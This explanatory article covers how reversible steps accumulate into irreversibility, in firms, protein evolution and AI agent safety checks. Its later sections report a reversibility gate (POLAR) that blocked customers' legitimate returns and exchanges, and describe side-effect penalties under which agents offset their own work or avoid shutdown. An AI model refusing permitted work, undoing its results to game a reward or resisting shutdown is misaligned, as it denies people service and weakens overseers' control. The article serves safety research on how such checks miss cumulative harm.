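# How sequences of individually reversible steps become irreversible

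## Basic ideas: undoing a step and undoing a sequence

Cumulative irreversibility occurs when nobody can undo a sequence of actions without unacceptable expense, effort or harm, even though someone could have undone each action when it was taken. Economists describe this pattern in the spread of technical standards, political scientists in the growth of public programmes, ecologists in the piecemeal loss of wetlands, and strategists in the gradual seizure of territory. These fields use different vocabularies, but a few terms cover most of the ideas.

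### States, steps and the cost of going back

A state is the condition of everything that somebody might later want back. The state of a half-cooked dinner includes what is in the pan, what is left in the fridge and who is already sitting at the table. Any description of a state leaves something out, and what it leaves out can matter later. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI agents, divides an agent's state into what the agent knows and what it has changed in the outside world. The paper omits elapsed time because nobody can recover it and it plays no part in the decision to roll back. That is reasonable for a program halfway through booking a flight, but it would be a poor choice for a firm, because people there forget old routines as time passes.

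A step is reversible if someone can restore the state just before it with acceptable effort and expense, as judged at the time of the step. For example, hanging a picture is reversible because a little filler hides the nail hole.

Reversal cost is the money, time, work and harm involved in getting back to an earlier state. For returning a coat bought by post, it is the return postage, the queue at the post office and a cold week without a coat. Mielniczuk and Pi (2016), in *Reversal Costs*, introduced the term for the cost of undoing a decision, and argued that such costs are present in all decision-making, although hardly anyone had studied them.

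An exit is a working route back to an earlier state or to an acceptable alternative. For example, someone who moves to a new city has an exit if they sublet their old flat instead of giving it up.

### Reversible by someone, at some cost, within some time

The word "irreversible" needs a definition, because otherwise it could apply to every change or to none. Sunstein (2010) pointed out in *Irreversibility* that any loss is in a sense irreversible because time flows. In *Irreversible Social Change*, Pols and Romijn (2013) raised the opposite concern that people could in principle undo the effects of any change with enough time, energy and resources. A usable definition has to fall between these extremes, but many researchers never give one. A January 2025 review in PNAS Nexus, *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, found no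 explicit definition in 74.7% of the articles it analysed that used the terms substantively. Manson (2007) had earlier separated thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of the word, so the same change might be irreversible in one sense and reversible in another.

Pols and Romijn address this problem by defining irreversibility relative to a party. They call a change irreversible for a party if its effects will probably last for that party's lifetime or longer, the party neither has nor can acquire the means to undo them, and the change destroys something the party has reason to think irreplaceable (or creates something the party has reason to think has no equivalent). A new law can therefore be irreversible for a citizen but reversible for the government. When Tanzania's government gave foreign investors 99-year leases on land, the country could expect to get the land back one day, but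 the smallholders who lost the use of it could not.

A lifetime is a hard measure to apply to a firm or a ministry, and most practical decisions depend on a lower threshold, which is whether undoing the step would take more money or effort than the party is willing to spend. Reversibility is still relative under this threshold, so the question "Can we undo this?" is incomplete without saying who would undo it, what that would take and how long the chance lasts. For example, a shopper can return a coat for the price of postage, but only within thirty days, and the shop cannot return it on the shopper's behalf.

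*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets out the conditions for a narrower case, AI agents acting on files, databases and messages. Exact restoration requires a full record of the earlier state. Whoever acted must also be able to write that state back without another person's help, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. Where exact restoration fails, a compensating action may be enough. Such an action makes up for the earlier one without restoring the earlier state exactly, as a refund less a fee does. Waghmare and Sufi accept it only if its cost is bounded and knowable.

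Their experiments also show an easily forgotten drawback of restoring a saved state. They had a program edit a file, added a second writer's changes, and then restored the saved copy of the whole file. In every such trial, this returned the file to exactly its starting content but erased the second writer's work. A check that looked only at whether the old state had come back would have counted this as a success.

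### How a way back closes

An early step can become harder to undo long after it is taken, as later steps come to rely on it. This is called entrenchment. For example, moving a kitchen sink only requires changing the drawing while the kitchen is still being designed. Once the pipes are in, it requires a plumber, and once the worktop and tiles are on, it also requires a joiner and a tiler.

In *Two-way doors sometimes lock behind you*, the engineering blogger fffej describes a team that adopts a service for feature flags, the switches that turn parts of a program on and off. The team records that swapping to another provider would take a couple of days, which may well be right at the time. Then the product staff start using the flags to decide which customers get which features, the data scientists run experiments with them, and the release system and a dashboard come to rely on them. Replacing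 the flags in the code is still simple, but replacing them across the organisation has become a project. fffej compares the original choice to a financial option, a right to switch later at a set price, except that here the work needed to switch only ever increases.

Going back does not have to keep getting harder. The same post recommends ways to limit the difficulty, such as forbidding other services to read the flags directly, and a better migration tool could reduce it. But limiting it takes continuing effort, and a team that believes it can already go back easily has little reason to make that effort.

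Sometimes a party gains by making a step harder for others to undo. Antonioli and Trombetta's *Reversal Costs and Executive Overreach* models a government that aggressively carries out a legally doubtful policy before a court has ruled on it. By the time the judges decide, people have come to rely on the policy, so striking it down has become disruptive.

A ratchet is a process that moves easily in one direction but only with difficulty, or not at all, in the other. For example, a cable tie tightens with one pull but has to be cut off.

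Lock-in is a state that persists because leaving it would take more money, time or effort than any party able to leave is willing to give up. For example, a household may stay with a bank it dislikes because moving every standing order would take more evenings than anyone in the household will give up. The household could still leave, and the definition does not require leaving to be impossible.

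An outcome is path dependent when it depends on the order of earlier events as well as on present conditions. If each newcomer to an office takes the best free desk, the seating plan years later still depends on the order in which people joined.

These ideas often apply together, but one can apply without the others. Path dependence alone does not prevent reversal, since the office could redraw its seating plan in an afternoon. Signing a ten-year lease can produce lock-in in a single step. Cumulative irreversibility occurs when a series of small steps, each reversible on its own, leads to a state that cannot be undone.

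### Five steps to a new billing system

Suppose a firm sends monthly bills to 40,000 households. Its old process relies on a licensed program and on six clerks who know which blocks of flats share a meter and which tariffs the program gets wrong. The firm buys a new system and changes over in five steps. Before approving each step, a manager asks whether the firm could undo it.

1. In January the firm runs the new system beside the old process and compares the bills. To undo this, it switches the new system off.
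2. In March it sends new customers to the new system. To undo this, the clerks type a few hundred accounts into the old program.
3. Between May and August it moves the existing customers across in batches. The old database is still there and the clerks still know it, so undoing the move means a hard fortnight of loading recent changes back.
4. In September it reassigns the clerks. To undo this, the manager calls them back from two floors up.
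5. In December it ends the old licence. To undo this, it buys the licence again, which the vendor still sells.

The manager approves all five, and every answer is true at the time. The plan is not unusual. PortaOne's *From Legacy to Done*, a vendor's account of its own project, describes a similar order of work at the telecoms company Cgates. Cgates hesitated between a single switch-over and a phased one, then ran the old and new systems in parallel. From April 2023 it sent all new subscribers to the new system and moved the others in batches. The migration covered 137,325 subscribers, and the finished arrangement connected 12 distinct systems.

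A year after the last step, the imaginary firm discovers that its new system misprices a group of tariffs, and the supplier cannot say when it will fix the error. Such problems are common enough. *Lessons learned on software implementation projects* (2018), by the British energy regulator Ofgem, reports significant problems with energy companies' new software, particularly for billing and customer service, some serious enough that Ofgem used its enforcement powers. Before the systems went live, Ofgem had seen problems with the functions that regulation required, with testing and with staff training.

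So the manager looks for a way to return to the old system. The vendor no longer sells the old program. Three of the six clerks have left or retired, and the other three remember the routine but not the exceptions. The old database is more than a year out of date and has no fields for the firm's newer tariffs. The accounts department, the debt collectors and the website all now use the new system. Deloitte describes the same process in telecoms, where links between billing and the rest of the business entrenched the billing platform at the centre of operations.

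The firm could still rebuild the old process in principle, but it would have to commission software, train clerks, convert the data and reconnect three departments. This is estimated to cost several times the price of the new system, so the directors choose to live with the faults. The firm is now locked in, even though a careful person had checked the steps that led there.

Giving up the old process may still have been right. Two billing systems cost more to run than one, and most of the savings that justified the project came from the last two steps. Pols and Romijn allow that an irreversible change can be an improvement, and fffej advises teams to stop maintaining a way back when it is not worth the upkeep. The problem with the billing project is only that no one at the firm ever decided to give up the way back, because each of the manager's five decisions was about something smaller.

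### Two questions

Why does a firm miss this kind of loss when it approves each step separately, even if each approval was sound? Can someone instead judge the whole plan before the first step, while the firm can still exit?

The manager used a stepwise check, which judges each action alone against the state just before it. One problem with this check is that buying back the licence would have returned the firm to its state in December, when it had no billing clerks, rather than to its starting point in January. Judging the whole plan is hard because it requires forecasting who will still work at the firm, what other departments will have built and what vendors will still sell. A reviewer who insisted on certainty about these forecasts would never approve anything.

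The same questions arise for AI agents, which are systems that can use tools to act, for instance by running code or sending messages. Their plans have grown long. In *Long-horizon agents and durable execution*, Prakash (2026) describes an agent that collects quotes for stock, waits two days for a manager to approve the price, places the order and follows it for three weeks, during which the supplier may raise the price. *Building always-on agents* (2026), a guide from Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, covers agents that run indefinitely. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) observes that in long tasks, later steps depend on earlier ones and the options for recovery shrink as the work proceeds. Yet people often approve such work one action at a time, which is the default in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Some researchers are automating this check. In *POLAR*,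 for example, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) score the reversibility of an agent's proposed actions before they run. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, recommends measuring whole episodes as well as single steps, because a system can look safe on average and still produce a rare, catastrophic chain of steps.

Judging steps one at a time can make an agent's work look reassuringly reversible. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that only 0.8% of the agent actions in its sample from the company's public API appeared irreversible. The researchers had to classify each action in isolation and could not reconstruct how the actions combined into longer sequences. The same method would classify none of the five steps in the billing project as irreversible.

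## Why undoable steps can add up to something that cannot be undone

If people can undo each step of a plan, it seems that they can undo the whole plan by reversing the steps in the opposite order, just as they take off their shoes before their socks. Suppose the plan has n steps and leads from state 0 to state n. Undoing step n takes them back to state n − 1. There they can undo step n − 1, and so on until they reach state 0.

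The argument works wherever its assumptions hold, as they do for a Rubik's cube. Someone who scrambles a cube with two hundred turns and writes them down can restore it by making the opposite turns in reverse order. Only the positions of the coloured squares matter, every turn can be made at any time, an extra turn takes almost no effort, and nobody else touches the cube in the meantime.

Most plans fail at least one of these conditions. A manager can then correctly judge that each step is reversible and wrongly conclude that the whole plan is too. This can happen in several ways.

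### Costs and exits

A step counts as reversible only if somebody can afford to undo it, and someone who can afford to undo any one of ten steps may not be able to afford to undo them all. Suppose a firm keeps £5,000 in reserve to fix mistakes and takes ten steps that would each cost £2,000 to undo. The manager compares £2,000 with £5,000 each time and approves every step, but undoing all ten would cost £20,000. The firm can no longer afford to return to its starting point after the third step, when the total reaches £6,000, although that step is no different from the first. A manager who kept a running total, or reversal budget, would have noticed this.

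In practice, the difficulty of undoing a series of steps is not always the sum of the difficulties of undoing each one. It can be less, since restoring one backup may undo ten edits with no more work than undoing one. It can also be more. Suppose ten departments would each need the same engineer for a week to go back to their old software. Any one of them could have her next week, but if all ten went back, the last would wait more than two months.

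Exits can also substitute for each other. If a village has two bridges, the county can close either one for a year and add about ten minutes a day to the villagers' travel, because they can use the other. Closing both cuts the village off. A running total of the harm from each closure would understate the damage, because most of it comes from the combination.

Anyone who looks at the map just before the second closure will see that it removes the last way out. This is easier to miss when the list of exits was made at the start of the plan, or when two authorities approve their closures in the same week and each, perhaps after checking carefully, assumes the other's bridge will stay open.

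### Small errors and long odds

The proof also assumes that each reversal is exact. Many reversals are only approximate, and compensating actions leave some effects in place by design. If each of n reversals is off by an amount e, the final state can differ from the starting state by as much as n times e.

Suppose a walker crosses a moor in fifty legs and then retraces them in fog, with each return leg adding an error of two metres. If the errors all point the same way, the walker finishes 100 metres from the start. If they point in random directions, they partly cancel, and the typical miss grows with the square root of the number of legs, to about 14 metres. That may be close enough to find a car park, but whoever judged the return legs safe assumed that each would begin in the right place. A walker who is off course may miss a footbridge halfway home and be unable to walk the next leg.

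Uncertain reversals cause a similar problem. If each of twenty reversals has a 95% chance of working, and failures are independent, the chance that all twenty work is 0.95^20, or about 36%. The chance drops below one half at the fourteenth step. To have a 95% chance of undoing the whole plan, the planner would need each reversal to be about 99.7% reliable, a much stricter standard than a planner would probably apply to a single step.

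This calculation depends heavily on whether the reversals are independent. If all twenty use the same backup, they will mostly succeed or fail together, and the chance that all of them succeed stays near 95%. If no two failures can coincide, the twenty 5% risks add up to 100%, and one reversal is certain to fail. A planner who knows only that each step is "95% reversible" therefore knows very little about whether the whole plan can be reversed.

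### Time, other people and missing details

Many steps can be undone only for a limited time. Someone furnishing a flat buys a bed, a wardrobe ten days later and a desk ten days after that, each with a thirty-day right of return. On day 35 they can still return the wardrobe and the desk, but they must keep the bed. They could have returned all three only until day 30, when the first return period ended. Having to undo steps in reverse order makes this worse, because the earliest step must wait until last and its period often runs out first. Any delay in discovering that the plan was a mistake also uses up the time available.

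Other people also act in the meantime. A council might close its swimming pool for a trial year, knowing that it can reopen the building later. By the end of the year, the swimming club has signed a lease elsewhere and the instructors have found other work. The council can still reopen the building, but it can't run the pool as before unless the club and the instructors agree to return. Going back can also harm someone else, as in Waghmare and Sufi's experiment, where restoring a saved file was easy but erased a second writer's work.

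Undoing a step can also leave behind effects that the description of the state omits, and these can accumulate. Suppose a landlord gives a tenant notice and withdraws it a fortnight later. On paper, the tenancy is what it was before. But the tenant has spent two weekends looking at flats, has told her employer she may be moving, and no longer believes the landlord's assurances. If the landlord does this three times, the tenant will probably leave, even though every notice was withdrawn.

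People usually overlook changes in skills, trust and reliance because nobody tracks them. These changes are also too slow to notice by comparing one day with the day before. A system can also show hysteresis, which means it stays in its new state even after outside conditions return to their old values.

### When later steps rest on an early one

Unlike the others, the last problem can arise even if every assumption in the proof is true. The proof covers undoing everything, but people usually want to undo only one thing. A firm that regrets a decision from January wants to correct it and keep the eleven months of work that followed, but undoing the steps in reverse order would mean throwing that work away.

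Undoing step 1 right after taking it is different from undoing it after step 12. The manager who approved step 1 considered only whether it could be undone right away. By December, entrenchment may have made it impossible to undo step 1 alone, because steps 4, 7 and 9 would fail without it. The firm may still be able to go back, but only by undoing every step.

It is hard to measure how often this happens in a firm because nobody can rerun the year with one decision reversed, but biologists can run a very similar experiment with proteins.

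### Entrenchment in proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids that usually works only if it folds into the right shape. Proteins evolve largely by changing one amino acid at a time, and biologists call such a change a substitution once it has spread through a whole population. Purifying selection weeds out harmful changes, which keeps a protein doing its existing job. Joshua Plotkin, a biologist at the University of Pennsylvania, called purifying selection "the simplest, most boring type of evolution you can imagine" in Penn Current's *Simple type of evolution not so simple after all* (2015). It works much like a stepwise check, because a mutation spreads or disappears according to its effect on the protein as it is now, regardless of how it will affect later options.

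Shah, McCandlish and Plotkin (2014), in *Historical Contingency and Entrenchment in Protein Evolution Under Purifying Selection*, simulated this process for a bacterial protein of 238 amino acids. At each step, their program proposed ten replacements, two deletions and one insertion. It estimated the stability of each altered protein and assigned it a lower fitness the further that stability was from the original value. One of the thirteen then spread through a population of 10,000, with odds that depended on its fitness. They ran the simulation 100 times, for 50 substitutions each. The steps were practically harmless, since all 50 together lowered fitness by only about 0.05% on average.

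The researchers then reversed single substitutions at later points in each run and compared the loss of fitness with the loss from reversing them immediately. The later reversal was more harmful in about 81% of cases. The average increase in harm was about 18, on a scale where effects smaller than 1 are nearly neutral and a harm greater than 20 is practically lethal. For 60% of substitutions, the harm tended to keep growing as further changes accumulated, but the other 40% did not become steadily harder to undo.

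In *Contingency and entrenchment in protein evolution under purifying selection*, Shah, McCandlish and Plotkin (2015) found that the combined effect of random mutations on a protein's stability was almost exactly the sum of their separate effects. The mutations that spread were unusual because most would have been harmful without particular earlier substitutions, and they spread because those substitutions were already there. Selection had therefore filled the protein with changes that relied on one another. This is a problem for stepwise checks in general, because a manager who approves steps that fit well with what is already in place will also tend to collect steps that depend on it.

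Simulations can be wrong about chemistry, but *Pervasive contingency and entrenchment in a billion years of Hsp90 evolution* (Starr, Flynn and colleagues, 2018) reports the same pattern in living yeast. Hsp90 is a protein that helps other proteins fold. The researchers reconstructed one region's evolution over about a billion years and identified 98 ancestral amino acids that modern yeast has lost. They then restored each one individually. An estimated 93% of these reversals reduced the yeast's fitness, although other statistical methods gave figures between 54% and 95%.

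The researchers then restored, all at once, the 42 amino acids in which an ancestor from roughly 450 million years ago differed from modern yeast. If the separate harms had simply accumulated, the yeast would have had a fitness of 0.65, compared with 1 for modern yeast. Its actual fitness was 0.99. The old version still worked almost perfectly as a whole, although most of these amino acids were harmful when restored individually.

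An older ancestor differed at 60 places, and restoring all of them gave a fitness of only 0.43. Most of the shortfall came from a single amino acid outside the restored region of the protein, so the list of 60 had left it out. Restoring that one as well raised fitness to 0.96.

Evolution cannot replace 42 amino acids at once, so a protein would have to return through a series of intermediate forms that also work, and the order of the changes matters. *Predominance of positive epistasis among drug resistance-associated mutations in HIV-1 protease* maps the routes between the ordinary virus and variants with up to four resistance mutations. One four-mutation variant has both a passable route and a blocked route back to the ordinary virus, and the two differ only in which mutation is reversed first.

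Entrenchment can also be quick. Hemagglutinin, the protein that influenza viruses use to enter cells, is the main target of human antibodies. In 2020 a change appeared at site 195 of this protein in H3N2, a seasonal flu virus, and the changed version soon replaced the older one. In *Pleiotropic mutational effects on function and stability constrain the antigenic evolution*, Yu, Kikawa and colleagues (2025) tested what would happen if a 2022 strain changed back. They used pseudoviruses, which can enter a cell once but cannot spread, and tested about 99% of the 9,576 possible single changes in the outer part of the protein.

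Reversing the change at site 195 badly impaired the virus's entry into cells. In a further test, each of the four reversals tried, including this one, cut the amount of infectious virus more than a hundredfold. The reversal at site 195 is harmful because of two later changes, at sites 159 and 160, that help the virus avoid antibodies. The amino acids acquired at those sites work well with the new amino acid at 195, but with the old one they weaken the virus's binding to the cell.

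The same experiment shows that entrenchment can be patchy. Outside the pocket that binds to the cell, all but one of the reversals left the virus able to enter cells. Yu and colleagues also found almost no entrenchment in the protein's stability in acid. *Mapping mutational effects along the evolutionary landscape of HIV envelope* likewise reports that only some of the differences between the surface proteins of two HIV strains had become entrenched. So the fact that later steps followed an early one does not show that they depend on it.

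Where dependence exists, it may have several layers. Schulz, Zarzycki and colleagues (2024), in *Layered entrenchment maintains essentiality in the evolution of Form I Rubisco complexes*, studied Rubisco, the enzyme that captures carbon dioxide in photosynthesis. The form found in plants has eight large subunits, which carry out the reaction, and eight small ones. Its distant ancestors worked without the small ones. A single historical substitution was enough to make the small subunits necessary, because without them the large ones now clumped into insoluble fibres.

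The researchers removed this dependence from a later ancestor by changing 14 amino acids back. The enzyme now dissolved well without its small subunits, but it was still inactive. The researchers then found other ways the enzyme could come to depend on the small subunits. For instance, three different substitutions made the group of eight large subunits split into pairs, which reduced the enzyme's activity by about 90% until the researchers added the small subunits. Someone who knew only about the clumping would have fixed it and expected the old arrangement to work.

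A protein may recover a lost activity even when it cannot return to its original form. *Reverse evolution leads to genotypic incompatibility despite functional and active site convergence* describes an enzyme that researchers evolved in the laboratory towards a new activity and then back towards its original one. One early change had reduced the original activity, so reversing it would have been an improvement at the time, but after later changes the same reversal was harmful. Some other changes became easier to reverse. New mutations also opened a different route back to the original activity, though they did not restore the original protein.

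### How much entrenchment comes from harmless change?

These experiments leave little doubt that entrenchment happens. Biologists disagree about how much of it results from neutral evolution, in which changes spread by chance because they make almost no difference. Schmelkin, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Epistasis plays a limited role in driving entrenchment during neutral protein evolution*, argue that very little does. Epistasis means that one mutation's effect depends on which others are present.

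Schmelkin and colleagues used a Potts model, which scores a protein by how well each amino acid suits its position and how well each pair of amino acids goes together. Researchers estimate these preferences from natural proteins, here about 26,000 related sequences. Earlier simulations with similar models had produced entrenchment. Schmelkin and colleagues object that the 26,000 sequences come from proteins with different jobs, including hormone receptors and light receptors, so a simulated hormone receptor can drift towards a sequence suited to another job. When they reran the earlier method, as few as three substitutions could take a simulated protein's score outside the range found among its real counterparts in other vertebrates.

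They therefore added a rule that rejects any substitution that takes the score outside this range. For one receptor, they ran the simulation until an average of 52 of the 268 amino acids differed from the starting sequence, then reversed the changes one at a time. Only 3.36% of the reversals took the score outside the range. Reversals raised the score about as often as they lowered it.

The two teams' results probably differ because they scored the proteins differently. The length of the simulated history does not explain the difference, since both teams let about a fifth of the protein change. Shah and colleagues calculated stability from a model of the protein's structure. Schmelkin and colleagues inferred their scores from patterns in natural sequences, which they argue capture interactions between amino acids that programs for predicting stability can miss. But a pattern that holds across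 thousands of related proteins may not describe any one of them well, which is why they needed the extra rule.

The teams also used different tests. Shah and colleagues counted any increase in the harm from reversing a substitution. Schmelkin and colleagues put more weight on whether the protein stayed within the permitted range, which is an easier test to pass. For one receptor, the range is 16 units wide and the largest shift from any single reversal was 6.4, so only a protein already near the edge could fall outside. Even when they began with proteins near the edge, no more than 6% of reversals pushed the protein out of range. But the choice of test cannot explain why reversals helped about as often as they hurt in Schmelkin and colleagues' simulations, while Shah and colleagues found that reversal had become more harmful four times out of five.

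Schmelkin and colleagues conclude that strong entrenchment in nature probably reflects something other than neutral change, such as adaptation to new conditions. The influenza result would fit, since antibodies constantly favour new versions of hemagglutinin. But in the simulations by Shah and colleagues, adaptive substitutions became easier to reverse over time. *Senescence and entrenchment in evolution of amino acid sites*, an analysis of vertebrate and insect genomes, also found strong entrenchment at sites under purifying selection and the opposite at sites where selection favoured change. A review by Bisardi, Di Bari and colleagues (2026), *Modeling Protein Evolution with Generative Models*, treats the question as open and calls for more research on when entrenchment appears.

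Some of the disagreement may be about how small a harm is worth counting. To make slight effects visible, Starr and colleagues had reduced Hsp90 in their yeast to about 1% of its normal level. A typical reversal then slowed the yeast's growth by about 1% per generation. They estimate that at normal Hsp90 levels the effect would be about five parts in a million. Selection can act on a difference that small in a very large population of microbes, but in a population of 10,000 chance would outweigh it, and a biologist would call the same reversal neutral.

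## What step-by-step reversibility checks measure and what they miss

Many automated checks on AI agents assess one step at a time. Some block an action before it runs if there is no known way to undo it. Others, developed earlier for agents that learn by trial and error, reduce an agent's reward when it closes off options. Both approaches can catch a single disastrous step, but they can miss damage that builds up over many steps or becomes part of the baseline for judging later ones. They can also discourage an agent from returning to an earlier state.

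### A gate on tool calls

POLAR, which Kang and colleagues published in October 2026, checks an agent's tool calls (requests to a program to do something, such as cancel a booking) using a catalogue in which a person has recorded what each tool does and how to undo it. Each entry uses one of five relations. In the table, w reflects the person's confidence in the entry, from 0 to 1.

| Relation | Meaning | Example | Score |
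|---|---|---|---|
| Exact inverse | Another tool restores the earlier state | Locking an account, then unlocking it | w |
| Bounded reversibility | The action is reversible while a stated condition holds | Changing the baggage on a booking | w if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| Compensation | Another action makes up for most of the effect | Changing a flight and paying the fare difference | w × (1 − loss) |
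| Consumption | The action uses up something irreplaceable | Using a single-use certificate | 0 |
| External effect | Something leaves the system | Emailing a certificate | 0 |

When the agent proposes one or more calls, POLAR starts with the last one and looks for a way to undo each in turn, checking any conditions against the current database. If it finds a way for every call, it combines them into an inverse sequence, which is a candidate reverse plan. The score of the sequence is the score of its weakest step:

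score = min(score of step 1, ..., score of step n)

POLAR blocks the calls if it finds no complete sequence for undoing them or if the score is below 0.80. It doesn't run that sequence or simulate the state after the calls, so it doesn't test whether the sequence would undo them.

Taking the minimum means that one irreversible step brings the score to zero, however many harmless steps surround it, whereas an average could stay high despite that step. But the minimum doesn't reflect how losses accumulate across steps. Of 979 sequences that POLAR approved, 10.7% scored 0.81, the score for compensation with a relatively high loss. Ten steps that score 0.81 each also score 0.81 together, so they would pass, even though their product is 0.81^10, or about 0.12, far below the threshold.

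Multiplying the scores is only an illustration, because they are not probabilities. They combine a person's confidence in the catalogue with an estimate of what compensation leaves unrepaired. Still, a customer who pays ten rebooking fees loses more than one who pays a single fee, even though the minimum score is the same for both.

POLAR also calculates a cumulative loss, but only uses it to choose between inverse sequences that have already passed. Even a limit on this total would miss losses from calls approved earlier, because the search covers only the calls that the agent is proposing now. By contrast, *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) defines budgets for a whole route back.

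### What happened when researchers tested the gate

Kang and colleagues tried POLAR with six AI models on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. They attempted 150 runs with the gate and 150 without it for each combination of model and business. The average task score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was higher with the gate in eight of the eighteen combinations.

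The gains were largest on the airline tasks, where the four weaker models improved by 0.11 to 0.18. The two strongest models did worse in five of their six combinations. One of them, gpt-oss-120B, fell from 0.455 to 0.213 on the shop's tasks. This is discouraging because today's leading models are much stronger than any of the six.

In the shop, the gate mostly blocked returns, exchanges and cancellations, which the catalogue listed as external effects with a score of zero. Customers often have good reasons to ask for these, and refusing them probably explains much of the drop. A return also undoes a purchase, but a check that looks at each call alone cannot detect that the call undoes an earlier step.

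Even POLAR's gains may have little to do with finding inverse sequences. A separate test on airline tasks allowed only exact inverses. The airline catalogue contains none, so this version blocked nearly every call that would have changed anything. It raised the average score by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for POLAR. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the test cannot distinguish the effect of POLAR from that of blocking nearly all changes. A weak agent may simply do better when its actions are blocked. The higher scores also don't show that the gate prevented harm, because nobody independently labelled the blocked calls as harmful or harmless.

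### Taking account of earlier actions

A reversibility label that is correct when an agent acts can become wrong later. Waghmare and Sufi sort tool calls into five classes, from no effect to irreversible. They initially classed a commit in Git, a system for tracking versions of files, as restorable, because a standard command moves the history back by one commit. When they tested that command after a colleague had added a commit on top of the agent's, it removed the colleague's commit from the history and left the agent's in place.

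Waghmare and Sufi's software does take some account of an agent's earlier calls. Once the agent has read data, the software classifies any call that could send data out as irreversible, unless every destination is on an approved list. They applied this rule to recordings of 29 successful attacks on an agent. It would have paused the relevant action in all 29, compared with 18 for a simpler rule based on whether a call reads or writes. All 11 extra cases depended on treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak.

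*DreamGuard* (2026) goes further by scoring both the immediate danger of an action and the risk that has built up over the run, since an action that looks harmless alone can contribute to a bad outcome. But it scores danger rather than reversibility, and a series of harmless steps can still be hard to undo. *Revisable by Design* gives a whole task a reversibility ratio between 0 and 1. The task's tools determine this ratio before the run starts, so it cannot reflect what accumulates during it.

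### Penalties for closing off options

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as it can. An agent rewarded only for carrying a box across a room may break a vase on the way. Designers can't list everything it should leave alone, so some researchers looked for a general penalty for side effects. The main papers date from 2018 to 2020 and tested their methods on small grids. Though dated, they examine closely what baseline a check should use.

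Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, started from how easily an agent can get from one state to another. They defined the reachability of state x from state s as

R(s, x) = max E[γ^N]

where N is the number of steps the journey takes, E is the expected value, and the maximum is over all the ways the agent could act. The discount γ is between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9 and the best route always takes three steps, reachability is 0.9^3, or about 0.73. If there is no route, it is zero.

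A simple penalty would depend only on whether the agent can still reach the baseline. But that penalty is already at its maximum after one broken vase, so the agent has no reason to spare the next ninety-nine. Relative reachability instead averages the loss over all n possible states:

penalty = (1/n) × Σ max(R(b, x) − R(s, x), 0)

Here s is the current state and b is the baseline. Suppose there are four states and γ is 1. If the agent could reach all four from the baseline but can now reach only two, the penalty is 0.5.

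Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, generalised this idea from reaching states to pursuing goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of extra goals and penalises any change in how well it could achieve them:

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, nothing)|

Q_i(s, a) is the most reward that the agent could expect to earn on goal i after taking action a in state s. The agent then maximises

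R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

where R is now the reward for the task, λ controls the strength of the penalty, and scale(s) is the sum of the values Q_i(s, nothing). Dividing by the scale stops the units of the extra goals from affecting the result. The goals can be random, and five were enough to make the agent cautious in the tests. The formula counts gains as well as losses, so that an agent also pays a penalty for avoiding shutdown to keep its options open.

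Unlike POLAR's minimum, these penalties accumulate, because the agent maximises its total reward over time. They can also reflect combined effects. An agent that had demolished one of a village's two bridges would receive a large penalty for demolishing the other, since that would make far more states unreachable. But relative reachability measures only how long it takes to get back. As Krakovna and colleagues point out, a one-step route with a huge cost still counts as short.

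### Choosing what to compare with

The most obvious baseline is the agent's starting state. Measuring the total change from that state seems right for detecting cumulative irreversibility, but it also includes changes the agent didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues illustrated this with a conveyor belt carrying sushi to a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so an agent with this baseline took the dish off the belt to stop the customer from eating it.

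A baseline of what the world would be like now if the agent had never acted solves this problem, because the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway. But it can give the agent a reason to undo its own work. Suppose the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. Without the agent, the vase would have broken, so it counts as a deviation for as long as it stays intact. The agent therefore collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt, a behavior researchers call offsetting.

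The stepwise baseline compares the result of the agent's latest action with what would have happened if it had done nothing at that step. With this baseline, the agent leaves the sushi alone. It also has no reason to put the vase back, because it is penalised for each change only once. Turner and colleagues tested their method on five small maps designed to reveal bad behaviour. The method passed all five with the stepwise baseline, but failed two with the starting-state baseline and one with the never-acted baseline.

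### The open door

In its simplest form, the stepwise baseline misses delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact a moment later. By the time it hits the ground, it would break whether or not the agent did anything more, so the agent receives no penalty.

Inaction rollouts are meant to fix this. The agent simulates two futures in which it does nothing, one starting from the state after its action and one from the baseline. The vase breaks only in the future where the agent let go, so the agent receives a penalty when it drops the vase. Turner and colleagues compared the two futures at a single later moment, while Krakovna and colleagues added up the differences over all later moments, giving less weight to distant ones.

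Two years later, the same group showed in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) that rollouts still do not fully solve the problem. In their example, an agent must open the front door to go to a shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside.

Suppose the penalty for a broken vase is 5. When the agent opens the door, the rollout predicts that the vase will break, and the agent receives the penalty. Once outside, the agent could still close the door and save the vase. But the vase will break if the agent does nothing, so the broken vase is now the default, and leaving the door open adds no further penalty. Closing the door would not cancel the earlier penalty, so the agent has no reason to do it. If the agent instead compared the result with a world in which it had stayed at home, it would receive a penalty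 of 5 for leaving the door open and none for closing it.

The stepwise baseline sometimes discourages the agent from correcting the effects of its earlier actions. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, 2020) gives the example of a car that has accelerated towards a red light where a pedestrian is crossing. Once the car is moving, it will run the light by default, so the agent gets no extra penalty for hitting the pedestrian and would probably be penalized for stopping.

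Something similar can happen to the council that closes its swimming pool for a trial year. A good forecast on the day of closure might include the loss of the swimming club. After that, a closed pool is the default, so a monthly check that compares leaving it closed with doing nothing will find no difference, even in the last month when reopening would still bring the club back.

### Keeping future tasks possible

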